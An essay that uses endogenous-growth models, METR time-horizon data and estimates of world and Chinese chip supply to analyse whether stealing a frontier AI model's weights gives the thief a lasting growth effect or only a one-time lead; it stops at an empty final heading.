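# Does growth in computing power limit a stolen AI model to a one-time gain?

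## What does an actor gain by stealing an AI model, and what is a level effect?

Stealing an AI model means copying its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. During training, a program gradually adjusts these numbers as the model processes enormous amounts of text and other data, until the model performs well. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and modify it, even without the developer's consent. Companies fear such a theft for commercial reasons and governments for military ones, and both worry that a thief would remove the model's safeguards.

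A newer worry is that a stolen model could speed up the thief's own AI research. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, describe signs over the past year that AI systems are speeding up the development of better AI systems. A research-automating model, meaning one that could do most or all of an AI researcher's job, would differ from a chatbot because the thief could use it to develop its successor. The thief would clearly start from a better position, but it is much less clear whether it would also progress faster from then on. That depends on what sets the pace of AI progress.

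According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), there were no confirmed, publicly documented cases of weight theft as of December 2025. However, the American research organization RAND (2024) counted at least one, and arguably two, irreversible leaks of models that were among the most capable of their time. The models came from Meta and the French company Mistral.

### What the weights contain

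Weights are valuable to a thief because the victim has already paid to produce them. The largest expense is compute, or computing power, which means the number and quality of chips an actor can use for AI. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both models from 2023. The weights also embody the training data and algorithmic improvements used in training. A thief doesn't have to repeat any of this and needs only the architecture, which is the layout of the network that the weights fit into, and enough compute to run the model, which is much less than training requires.

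RAND thought that a thief might infer the architecture from the structure of the weights. In a forum discussion titled *How useful could stolen AI model weights be without knowing the architecture*, one contributor agreed that the file would reveal much of it, since it lists the network's parts and their sizes. Another guessed that working out the architecture could take anything from many person-months to millions of person-years, depending on how unusual the design was, but added that anyone able to steal the weights could probably steal some of the code too. Not knowing the architecture is therefore more likely to slow a thief than to stop one.

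Copying also leaves the original in place, so the victim keeps the model but is no longer the only one who has it. Economists call goods of this kind nonrival. Parker (2014), in the course notes *Theories of Endogenous Growth*, explains that everyone can use the same cookie recipe but not the same chocolate chips. Computer chips are rival goods, like the chocolate chips. Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, notes that a million workers can use a spreadsheet program that was written once, but they need a million computers.

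### What the thief does not get

An actor that steals a model gets the weights but none of the developer's compute, so it still has to find computers to run the model. What it can do with the model depends on its usable compute, meaning the chips it can actually run for AI after allowing for power, memory, networking, software and access. Compute budgets are far larger than the price of any one training run. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* puts OpenAI's compute commitments for 2026 at about $50 billion, roughly triple its budget for 2025.

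Developers use training compute to produce a final model, experimental compute to test research ideas, and inference compute to run a finished model, either for paying customers or for their own research. The research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million went into the final training runs of released models. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and other research. Experiments use much more compute than final training partly because researchers need a lot of it to find out whether a new algorithm still works at larger scale, as Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* explains.

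The thief gets the product of the final training run, including whatever the experiments contributed to that model, but not the record of what failed, the training data and code for the next model, or the staff who know why the last one came out as it did. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), makes the same distinction. Weights give a thief a capability it can deploy at once, while the techniques and design know-how behind them amount to "the capacity to build frontier AI". That know-how is spread across code, documents, conversations and staff members' memories, and even a thief who obtains it needs compute, data and engineers to use it.

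Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that weights can themselves reveal some of the innovations used to make them. Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, thinks they reveal little beyond the architecture, unless the developer trained the model on its internal documents, in which case the thief could ask the model about them. He also suspects that an intruder good enough to take the weights would already have taken many of the secrets.

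Algorithmic efficiency, written *A*, is the main alternative to compute as a source of progress. It measures how little training compute a developer needs to reach a given capability. If a new method reaches the same result with half the compute, *A* doubles. Cunningham and colleagues report that the training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, on a standard measure of prediction error fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or roughly 2.5 each year.

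Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency (*A*). Brass-Gershovich and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency has recently grown about threefold a year and the training compute of leading models about fivefold, so effective compute has grown about fifteenfold a year. The victim's high *A* helped produce the stolen weights, but stealing them raises the thief's *A* for its next training run only if the thief can learn better methods from the weights or the stolen model can discover them.

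### Level effects and growth effects

Economists distinguish changes that make a country richer from changes that make it grow faster. The standard example comes from Robert Solow's 1950s growth model. Suppose a country raises its saving rate from 20 to 30 percent of income. The extra saving pays for more machines, which raise output, and the country saves part of that additional output too. Parker explains that this process fades because each addition to the stock of machines raises output by less than the one before. Growth then returns to its earlier rate, which depends on growth in the labor force and technology, both of which the model takes as given. On the usual textbook assumption that capital earns a third of national income, the country ends up permanently about 22 percent richer than it would have been.

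This is a level effect, a change that moves an actor to a higher path without changing its long-run growth rate. A growth effect raises the long-run growth rate. On a chart with a logarithmic scale, where equal steps up the axis stand for equal multiplications (1, 10, 100), steady growth is a straight line whose slope is the growth rate. A level effect shifts that line up without changing its slope, while a growth effect makes it steeper.

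To compare the two with invented numbers, suppose an actor's best models double each year on some index of progress. In one case, the actor steals a model eight times as good as its own and then goes on doubling each year. In the other, it steals nothing but finds a way to triple each year.

| Year | No change | Line shifted up (level effect) | Steeper line (growth effect) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 8 | 1 |
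| 2 | 4 | 32 | 9 |
| 5 | 32 | 256 | 243 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 8,192 | 59,049 |

The theft puts the actor three years ahead, because an eightfold gain equals three annual doublings, and the lead is still three years a decade later. The steeper line starts with no advantage, catches up shortly after year five, and is about seven times as high by year ten.

But saving is only a loose analogy for stealing a model that automates research. The thief has in effect acquired researchers, and one might expect more or better researchers to make knowledge grow faster permanently. In the first models of growth through research, by Paul Romer and others around 1990, the growth rate is proportional to the amount of research, so doubling the number of researchers permanently doubles the growth rate. If AI progress worked like that, a theft that multiplied the thief's research effort would have a growth effect,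 not just a one-time gain.

The Stanford economist Charles Jones rejected this prediction in *R & D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (1995), arguing that it does not fit the record of the industrialized economies. He proposed a modified version of Romer's model that does. In Romer's model, a research staff of a given size delivers the same percentage improvement every year, however much it has already discovered. In Jones's version, the percentage shrinks as knowledge accumulates, so research effort has to keep growing to hold the growth rate steady.

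Jones (1998) explains in *Growth* that putting a larger share of the population into research speeds up growth for a while and leaves income at a higher level, but doesn't change the long-run growth rate. That rate depends on how fast the number of researchers grows, and so ultimately on population growth. The number of researchers affects only the level of income. Such a model settles into what economists call a balanced growth path, where every quantity grows at a constant rate.

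Some of the evidence comes from computer chips. Jones (2021) reports that the density of transistors on a chip grew at a stable rate of about 35 percent a year for decades, while the research effort behind it rose by a factor of 18. If growth had been proportional to research effort, the growth rate would also have risen by a factor of 18.

The same paper has an example that fits the stolen model rather well. Suppose each year of schooling makes a researcher 5 percent more productive, and every researcher gets 20 years of it. These researchers are much better than unschooled ones, but by a constant amount, so schooling cannot sustain growth by itself. Banerjee imagines a thief taking a model that its developer uses internally and that multiplies the speed of AI research by five. On Jones's account, this is a one-time rise in research effort, though in the first months the thief could hardly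 tell it from a growth effect. Progress jumps, but the easier discoveries run out sooner, and the rate falls back toward what the growth of research effort can support.

Level effects can be large, and they can dominate growth for longer than a human career. Jones calculates that population growth, the only source of long-run growth in his model, accounts for only about 20 percent of American growth since 1950. More than 80 percent came from rising education, a better allocation of talent and resources, and a growing share of people in research, all of which must eventually stop. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), an agenda for security research, warns that weight theft could erase years of technological advantage, which could be true even if the theft has only a level effect.

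### The argument in three steps

To carry Jones's result over to AI, one has to decide what corresponds to the population of researchers. When models do the research, the number of researchers is the number of copies an actor can run, and this depends on its chips. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) works through a model of this kind. Extending AI to more research tasks, without any gain in efficiency, spreads the same compute over more work and adds no researchers, and a fixed population of researchers cannot sustain exponential growth. A thief with an excellent stolen model and a fixed stock of chips would be in much that situation. The argument is then short:

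1. In the long run, the growth of usable compute sets the rate of AI progress.
2. Stolen weights do not change how fast the thief's usable compute grows.
3. So the theft shifts the thief's position once and leaves its long-run rate of progress where it was.

The third statement follows if the first two are true, and each of those can fail.

Premise 1 fails if better algorithms can drive progress alone. An algorithm that halves the compute needed to run an automated researcher doubles the number of researchers that the same chips can run, so *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* treats efficiency gains as growth in the AI workforce. If each round of improvement made the next one come faster, progress would keep speeding up even with compute and human labor fixed, a process called self-sustaining software acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that the feedback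 is not yet strong enough for this but is getting stronger. A thief that obtained a model past that threshold would gain accelerating progress as well as a better starting position.

Premise 2 fails if the stolen model speeds up hardware growth, for instance by helping the thief design chips, run chip factories, or build data centers and power supply more quickly. The theft would then affect the factor that sets the pace under premise 1. For a growth effect, the thief's stock of chips would have to keep growing at a faster rate, because a single jump in the stock would also be only a shift upward.

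## Why would compute growth set the long-run rate of AI progress?

Premise 1 comes from the equation behind Jones's growth model, with compute taking the place of researchers. Several recent models of AI systems doing AI research start from the same equation, as Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out. For algorithmic efficiency, *A*, it is:

dA/dt = δ · E^λ · A^(1−β)

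The left side is how fast *A* rises, in units of efficiency per year rather than percent. *E* is the research input from an actor's compute, whether the chips run experiments or copies of a model that does the researchers' thinking. The constant δ (delta) converts research into improvements.

The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for duplicated effort, which occurs when teams working at the same time repeat each other's experiments. Economists call this the stepping-on-toes effect. If λ is 1, doubling the research input doubles the rate of progress. If λ is 0.5, doubling the rate takes four times the input. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a paper on verifying agreements to restrain AI, uses 0.5 for the corresponding exponent. In its model, compute doubles every six months, so research capacity doubles only once a year.

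The exponent β (beta) allows for ideas getting harder to find, which economists call fishing out. If β were zero, the equation would be Romer's, and a fixed input would produce steady percentage gains. If β is 1, *A* drops out of the right side, and a fixed input adds the same amount each year, which is a shrinking percentage of a growing total. If β is above 1, the yearly amounts shrink too. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence, from industries ranging from agriculture to semiconductors, that the exponent on *A*, 1−β, is well below 1, so β is clearly above zero.

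### From the equation to the growth rate

Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate of *A*, written g_A:

g_A = δ · E^λ / A^β

This growth rate rises with research input and falls with progress already made. Suppose first that *E* never changes. *A* keeps rising, which raises the denominator, so g_A falls towards zero. Progress continues, but each doubling of *A* takes longer than the one before.

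Now suppose that *E* grows at a constant rate, g_E. The numerator then grows at the rate λ·g_E and the denominator at the rate β·g_A. The growth rate of *A* can hold steady only if the two are equal, which gives:

g_A = λ · g_E / β

*A*'s growth rate also moves towards this rate from any starting point. If *A* is growing more slowly than this, the numerator grows faster than the denominator, so *A*'s growth speeds up. If *A* is growing faster, the reverse happens and its growth slows down. A theft can push growth below or above this rate, as the two examples below show.

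The long-run growth rate depends only on λ, β and the growth of *E*, not on δ, the size of *E* or the starting value of *A*. More chips, better staff or a stolen head start can change how advanced an actor is at a given date, but not its long-run growth rate. Two actors whose compute grows equally fast will eventually progress equally fast, even if one has ten times as many chips. *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (2026) finds the same division in a model of a whole economy that also accumulates capital. The model has a single balanced growth path, and the factors that determine growth along the path are separate from those that determine its level and the transition towards it.

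### Stealing a stock of progress

A theft can affect the equation in two ways, with quite different consequences. It can raise *A* by giving the thief progress that the victim has already made, or raise *E* by making each of the thief's chips more productive in research.

Suppose λ and β are 1 and everyone's compute triples each year. The victim's *A* is 1 on the day of the theft and 3^t after t years. The thief has a tenth of the victim's compute, and without the theft its *A* would be a tenth of the victim's, or 0.1·3^t. The theft immediately raises the thief's *A* to 1, matching the victim's. After that, the thief adds to *A* with its own compute, so each year it adds a tenth of what the victim adds, and its *A* after t years is 1 + 0.1(3^t − 1).

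| Years after the theft | Victim | Thief without the theft | Thief with the theft | Gain from the theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 times |
| 1 | 3 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 4 times |
| 2 | 9 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 2 times |
| 3 | 27 | 2.7 | 3.6 | 1.33 times |
| 4 | 81 | 8.1 | 9 | 1.11 times |

After the theft, the thief's *A* is always 0.9 units higher than it would have been. That gain is very large when *A* would have been 0.1, but small when it would have been 8.1. The theft initially puts the thief 2.1 years ahead of where it would have been, but only about five weeks ahead four years later. The thief's *A* equals the victim's at first, but is only 40 percent of the victim's after one year and 11 percent after four.

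The theft lowers the thief's growth rate, because the thief has skipped the easier discoveries and now faces the victim's harder ones with a tenth of the compute. In the first year after the theft, the thief improves *A* by 20 percent, whereas it would have tripled *A* without the theft.

A stolen stock of progress has an even weaker effect than a level effect, because the thief drifts back to its old path as new progress outgrows what it stole. This happens sooner when compute grows faster, so a slowdown would make a stolen stock more valuable. If everyone's compute grew by only 50 percent a year, the thief would still be nearly 2.8 times as far along after four years as it would have been without the theft.

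The example is also generous to the thief, since it hands over the victim's entire *A*, which weights alone would probably not do.

### Stealing a better researcher

The other possibility fits a research-automating model better. Suppose the stolen model permanently makes every unit of the thief's compute *m* times as productive in research, so *E* becomes *m*·*E*. Multiplying by a constant doesn't change a growth rate, so g_A eventually returns to its earlier value, but the thief's path stays permanently higher than it would have been without the theft.

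How much higher is easiest to express in time. The thief has the research input that it would otherwise have had to wait for, until its compute had grown by a factor of *m*. That wait is:

lead = ln(m) / g_E

Here ln is the natural logarithm. If compute triples every year, g_E is ln(3), or about 1.1. If *m* is 10, the lead is 2.3 divided by 1.1, or about 2.1 years. The lead doesn't depend on λ or β, which cancel out. With the fivefold speed-up that Banerjee imagined, the lead would be about a year and a half.

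The thief gains this lead gradually. With the same numbers as before, its *A* grows 21-fold in the first year after the theft instead of tripling. It then grows by a factor of 3.9 in the second year, 3.2 in the third and 3.1 in the fourth. By the third year, growth is almost back to its usual rate, but the level remains higher. After one year, *A* is 7 times what it would have been without the theft. After two years it is 9 times, and the ratio approaches 10.

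Both examples involve a factor of ten and 2.1 years, but the gain from the stolen stock is immediate and temporary, while the gain from the multiplier builds slowly and lasts. A real theft would presumably bring some of each, with most of the lasting value coming from the multiplier. The multiplier improves the thief's prospects compared with what they were before the theft, but it doesn't by itself close the gap with the victim if the victim runs the same model.

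*m* multiplies the whole research input, and a model that works ten times as fast as a human researcher may not raise that input tenfold. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) uses a simple formula in which labor and compute for experiments matter about equally, so labor must become four times as productive to double the pace of algorithmic discovery. By that formula, a tenfold gain in labor raises total research input only about 3.2 times. If the input still tripled each year, the lead would be about one year instead of two.

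The other is that *m* has to stay fixed. If it grows at a rate g_m, the thief's research input grows at g_E + g_m, and the long-run growth rate becomes λ·(g_E + g_m)/β. That would be a growth effect for as long as *m* kept growing. Cotra likewise argues that a single jump isn't enough, because unless compute grows faster, AI has to give researchers an ever larger boost to hold the new pace.

### From compute growth to AI capabilities

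The equation describes algorithmic efficiency, which is hard to observe and isn't what governments or companies ultimately care about. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) connect algorithmic efficiency to what AI systems can do and ask how much a slowdown in compute growth would delay more capable AI.

Their measure of capability is the time horizon, developed by METR, an independent organization that tests AI systems. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, staff pay skilled people to complete software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, and record how long each task takes. They then run an AI system on the same tasks and fit a curve relating its chance of success to the human completion time. The 50 percent time horizon is the human completion time at which the curve gives the system a 50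 percent chance of success. OpenAI's GPT-5, for instance, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes on METR's original set of tasks. On tasks of about that length, it always succeeded at roughly a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the system can work alone. AI systems usually finish much faster. The horizon also doesn't imply that the system can do every two-hour office task, because the tasks measured are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, and the human times are closer to those of a new hire than to those of someone who knows the project.

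Whitfill and colleagues assume that the time horizon depends on effective compute, that is, on training compute multiplied by *A*. The growth rate of the horizon is then the growth rate of effective compute times an elasticity, which here means the percentage by which the horizon rises when training compute rises by 1 percent. Effective compute grows at the growth rate of training compute plus g_A. For g_A they substitute the result derived above, λ·g_E/β, with *E* standing for experimental compute. If training and experimental compute both grow in step with an actor's total research and development compute, at a rate g, it follows that:

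growth of time horizon = elasticity × (1 + λ/β) × g

If the elasticity is constant, horizon growth is proportional to compute growth, so halving compute growth halves horizon growth. Whitfill and colleagues infer that it is constant from two trends between 2019 and 2025: time horizons doubled about every seven months, and compute also grew at a steady rate. Given the model, both can be true only if the elasticity didn't change. They also argue that the slow drift towards the long-run rate can be ignored, because compute is growing so quickly that half of any deviation disappears within months.

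If the same result applied to a thief whose compute grew half as fast as the victim's, the thief's time horizon would also grow half as fast in the long run, however good the stolen model was.

Whitfill and colleagues tested one part of this on two families of openly available models, Llama 3.1 from Meta and Qwen 2.5 from the Chinese company Alibaba. Models within each family differ in size but share the same algorithms, so compute varies while *A* stays fixed. If the elasticity is constant, the logarithm of the time horizon should rise linearly with the logarithm of training compute, with the same slope in both families. A single slope accounted for about 91 percent of the variation that remained after allowing for differences between models and benchmarks, and for 95 percent after a correction for how efficiently Meta and Alibaba had used their compute. The line flattened somewhat at the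 top, and the researchers don't consider the evidence decisive.

The test covers the link from effective compute to capability, but not the link from compute to algorithmic progress, which a theft would have to break. The historical record can't settle whether compute drives algorithmic progress either. Compute, time horizons and the number of people working on AI all grew roughly exponentially in those years, so it is hard to tell which of them was responsible.

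Whitfill and colleagues also check what happens if human researchers matter. They give labor about two thirds of the weight in research, in line with an estimate for OpenAI, and assume that OpenAI's staff keeps growing by 60 percent a year. Halving compute growth then lowers the growth of the time horizon by about 45 percent instead of 50. If labor and compute grow at similar rates, the growth of the time horizon is again strictly proportional to compute growth. This is relevant to a thief whose model can automate research, because at a given level of efficiency the number of copies it can run grows only as fast as the thief's compute.

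### Forecasts under a compute slowdown

Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's projections of its compute spending up to 2030, in which growth stays near its historical pace until about 2028 and then slows. If compute growth continued at its historical pace, an AI system with a one-month time horizon at 50 percent reliability would arrive in 2029. Under OpenAI's projections, it would arrive in 2033. At 80 percent reliability, the slowdown would delay a one-month horizon by seven years.

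Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them falls in the slow period. If the returns to compute also diminish, as the flattening line for Llama and Qwen suggests they might, a one-week horizon at 50 percent reliability would arrive seven years late instead of two.

Newer data make these dates look too late. In January, METR (2026) revised its estimates using a larger set of tasks. The doubling time since 2019 remained about 196 days, but it was 131 days for models since 2023 and only 89 days for those since 2024. On the new tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, had a horizon of 5 hours and 20 minutes. If the horizon kept doubling every 89 days, it would reach one working month in early 2027, well before either forecast date.

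The faster trend also weakens the argument for a constant elasticity, which relied on steady growth in time horizons. Some of the acceleration may come from the way horizons are measured. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed METR's 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI systems than tasks that take 2. A tenfold gain from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Leading models passed through this easy range between GPT-4 in 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025. But this can't explain all of the acceleration, because the horizon then rose from one hour to more than five, entirely above the easy range, in the roughly nine months between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5.

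The measure is now reaching its limits. METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares horizons extrapolated from METR's data with figures that OpenAI and Google published about work inside their own companies. At 80 percent success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 and 41 times as long as the companies' own. If this ratio were constant, it would not affect growth rates or, therefore, the proportionality result. But according to Naam, the ratio is rising, which would mean that capabilities on real research tasks are growing more slowly than the benchmark suggests.

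### What the derivation assumes

The most important assumption is that *A* doesn't feed back into *E*. Whitfill and colleagues let experimental compute alone drive algorithmic progress. They call this assumption contestable and note that it rules out self-sustaining software acceleration from the start. Their result therefore isn't evidence against such an acceleration, and they say it applies only until one begins.

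Taken literally, their assumption is also very unfavorable to a thief. If only experimental compute matters, an automated researcher adds nothing to *E*, the multiplier *m* is 1, and the thief is left with the stolen stock of progress, which fades. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* makes the opposite simplification by treating compute mainly as a way to run automated researchers and setting aside the possibility that a shortage of compute for experiments holds them back.

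When AI does all the research, the amount of research labor is compute multiplied by the efficiency with which each chip runs the model. Ord adds this feedback by substituting that product for the research input, which raises the exponent on *A* from 1−β to 1+λ−β. If λ is larger than β, the exponent is above 1, and progress speeds up even on fixed compute. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, more capable models also make research more productive. The first half of its capability index takes about 15 months and the second half about 3, although compute grows at a constant rate.

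The derivation also assumes that λ and β are constant. The rate of progress may take a long time to approach its long-run value, and it approaches more slowly if compute growth slows.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain this, and tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to help from AI. The twofold estimate is shaky because it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when models from other developers are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

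If the finding is right, progress and compute are no longer strictly proportional at Anthropic. The long-run result could still hold, because a one-time jump in research productivity would also speed up progress for a while. But the worked example suggests that most of the extra speed from a single jump disappears within a year or so, and Cotra dates the faster pace at Anthropic to October 2025. If AI is still sustaining that pace a year later, its contribution has probably kept growing, as *m* does in the formula when g_m is above zero. A thief that copied one of Anthropic's models today would get the current value of *m*, but would have to develop the next model itself to keep *m* growing.

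## How much computing power could a thief put behind the stolen model?

The formulas above depend on how much compute a thief has and how fast it grows. Researchers usually count compute in H100-equivalents. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that first shipped in 2022, and a newer chip that performs twice as many 8-bit calculations per second counts as two H100s.

### World compute and who has it

Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds*, estimated that world AI computing capacity had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Growth has since slowed. Epoch AI now finds that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months, after growing roughly sixfold in 2023. There are hints of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between chip generations.

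A stolen model gives the thief a longer lead when computing power grows more slowly. If the model makes the thief's compute ten times as productive in research, the formula for the lead gives 1.9 years when compute grows 3.3-fold a year, and 2.5 years when it grows 2.5-fold a year.

The world's stock of AI computing power is still growing very quickly. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) puts the total at more than 15 million in January, drawing over 10 gigawatts of power. Epoch AI expects Nvidia alone to ship another 23 million in 2026. If a thief stopped acquiring chips in January, its share of the world's compute would therefore fall by more than half within the year.

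Most of this compute is American. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that 72 percent of the AI compute sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*.

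The companies a thief would most want to rob own rather little computing power. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their chips from cloud companies (Epoch AI, *Our estimates of how much computing power is used*, 2026), while Google's AI lab has to share the company's chips with its other divisions and outside customers. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20 to 30 percent of the world's AI compute in 2025.

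Anthropic's and OpenAI's use of computing power is growing faster than the world total. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. A thief whose computing power grew only as fast as the world total would fall further behind either company every year.

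### China's supply of chips

China is the best-documented case of a capable state with too few chips. Excluding smuggled chips, Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of world AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. That share has fallen over time, so their stock has grown more slowly than the world's.

Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, to produce 1.5 million of them in 2026, nearly twice as many as in 2025. Together they would have the computing power of only 880,000 Nvidia H100s. That is less than 4 percent of Nvidia's output, because Huawei would make about a quarter as many chips, each with roughly a seventh of the computing power of an Nvidia chip.

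The tightest limit at present is high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor to feed it data. Chinese factories make enough for only about 240,000 of this year's 1.5 million chips. Half of the chips use slower memory, and most of the rest depend on foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled in. Epoch AI expects that supply to run out this year. If Huawei had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

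More memory would only partly close Huawei's gap with Nvidia in computing power. Between 2026 and 2028, Nvidia's advantage in the supply of usable memory should shrink from 73-fold to 11-fold, but its advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory should grow from nearly threefold to ninefold. The second gap is largely due to American export controls on chip-making machines, which keep Huawei's manufacturer, SMIC, from packing transistors as densely as its Taiwanese competitor TSMC.

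If Huawei's share stayed at 1 percent, its output would still be growing as fast as Nvidia's. Its disadvantage would then be mostly that it produces less, at least until the stolen model starts helping to build chip factories.

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but it has changed the rules repeatedly. In April 2025 it began to require licenses for the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier rules. It lifted that restriction in July, but China then limited H20 imports. The H200, a stronger Nvidia chip, would matter much more. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American research institute, estimates that exports of three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029. A change in American policy could therefore add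 more to a Chinese thief's computing power in one year than several years of Huawei's growth.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is roughly a third of the country's total and about as much as xAI had at the time.

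The estimate combines two lines of evidence. The first is indictments and press reports of chips diverted from legitimate supply chains. In one case, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips. The second is the number of dealers selling banned chips inside China and the size of their orders. Known allegations cover nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and much of the uncertainty is about how many cases have gone undetected. Trade statistics also suggest large flows. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

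Epoch AI estimates that chip smuggling tripled from about 160,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025. That briefly matched the growth of a leading American company's compute, but smugglers would have to keep tripling their deliveries to sustain that growth rate. Tighter controls caused part of the increase, and American authorities have since broken up several of the largest operations.

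Chinese companies have also rented chips in other countries, which until recently was generally legal. King (2026) suggests in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* that renting even a modest share of American cloud capacity could raise China's AI compute by more than 60 percent. Nobody outside the cloud companies knows how much Chinese companies actually rent.

In November 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers American export controls, issued a rule meant to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around the chip restrictions (BIS, 2026). The rule took effect on November 19, according to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule requires a license for advanced chips used in data centers that provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered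 in China. It also requires a license to ship such chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for customers headquartered in the United States.

It is too early to tell how well the rule works. Running stolen weights on rented chips would be awkward in any case, because the thief would have to load them onto someone else's computers, quite possibly those of one of the victim's business partners.

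China has more computing power than "short of chips" might suggest. If 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents were a third of China's total, the country had about two million at the end of 2025. OpenAI had about 1.1 million that October. If the Chinese government had stolen OpenAI's model and could pool every AI chip in the country, it would have had more compute than OpenAI.

But it would have had to take those chips from Chinese companies that already had too few. *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* (Feldgoise, Dohmen and Bresnick, 2026) notes that China cannot make enough advanced chips even for its own firms. A single Chinese company, or a secret program with a few data centers, would have far less computing power than the national total.

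### Installed chips and usable compute

An H100-equivalent measures how much arithmetic a chip can do in theory. How much of that a thief could use depends partly on the chip's memory. To generate text, the chip has to read the model's weights from memory over and over, so it often spends more time waiting for data than calculating.

Huawei's chips vary a lot in this respect. Half of this year's output is the Ascend 950PR, whose memory is half as fast as its predecessor's. According to Epoch AI, Huawei designed it to process the text a user gives a model, which takes more arithmetic and less memory speed than writing a reply does. A second version, the 950DT, does about half as many calculations per second as an H100 but has comparable memory speed, so it is better at writing text than its H100-equivalent rating implies. Per dollar, its memory may be as fast as that of Nvidia's much stronger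 B300. A thief with enough 950DTs might be able to run the stolen model fairly cheaply but still lack the arithmetic speed to train a successor.

Training also depends on networking, because the largest training runs use tens of thousands of chips, which sit idle while they wait for results from one another. Huawei is most competitive in networking. It links 384 chips into a single fast system, compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard rack, and this partly makes up for its weaker chips.

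Huawei's software is a bigger handicap. Its programming tools are much less mature than Nvidia's, so its chips reach a smaller fraction of their theoretical speed. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines a claim by the Chinese delivery company Meituan that it trained a model with a trillion parameters, or weights, on 50,000 Chinese chips. If the claim is right, the software gap does not prevent the training of very large models. A thief would also have to adapt the stolen model to hardware that its developer probably never used.

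Electricity is the last constraint. Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, holds about 81,000 H100-equivalents and uses 170 megawatts for its computing equipment, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). That is about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, roughly three times the world average implied by The Decoder's totals. The site has 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

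Newer chips are widening the gap in usable compute by more than counts of H100-equivalents show. Epoch AI measures the world's capacity to run AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) with an index that accounts for memory and the connections between chips. That capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Buyers of the latest hardware got most of the extra growth, and a thief relying on older or smuggled chips would get less of it.

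### What it takes to run an automated researcher

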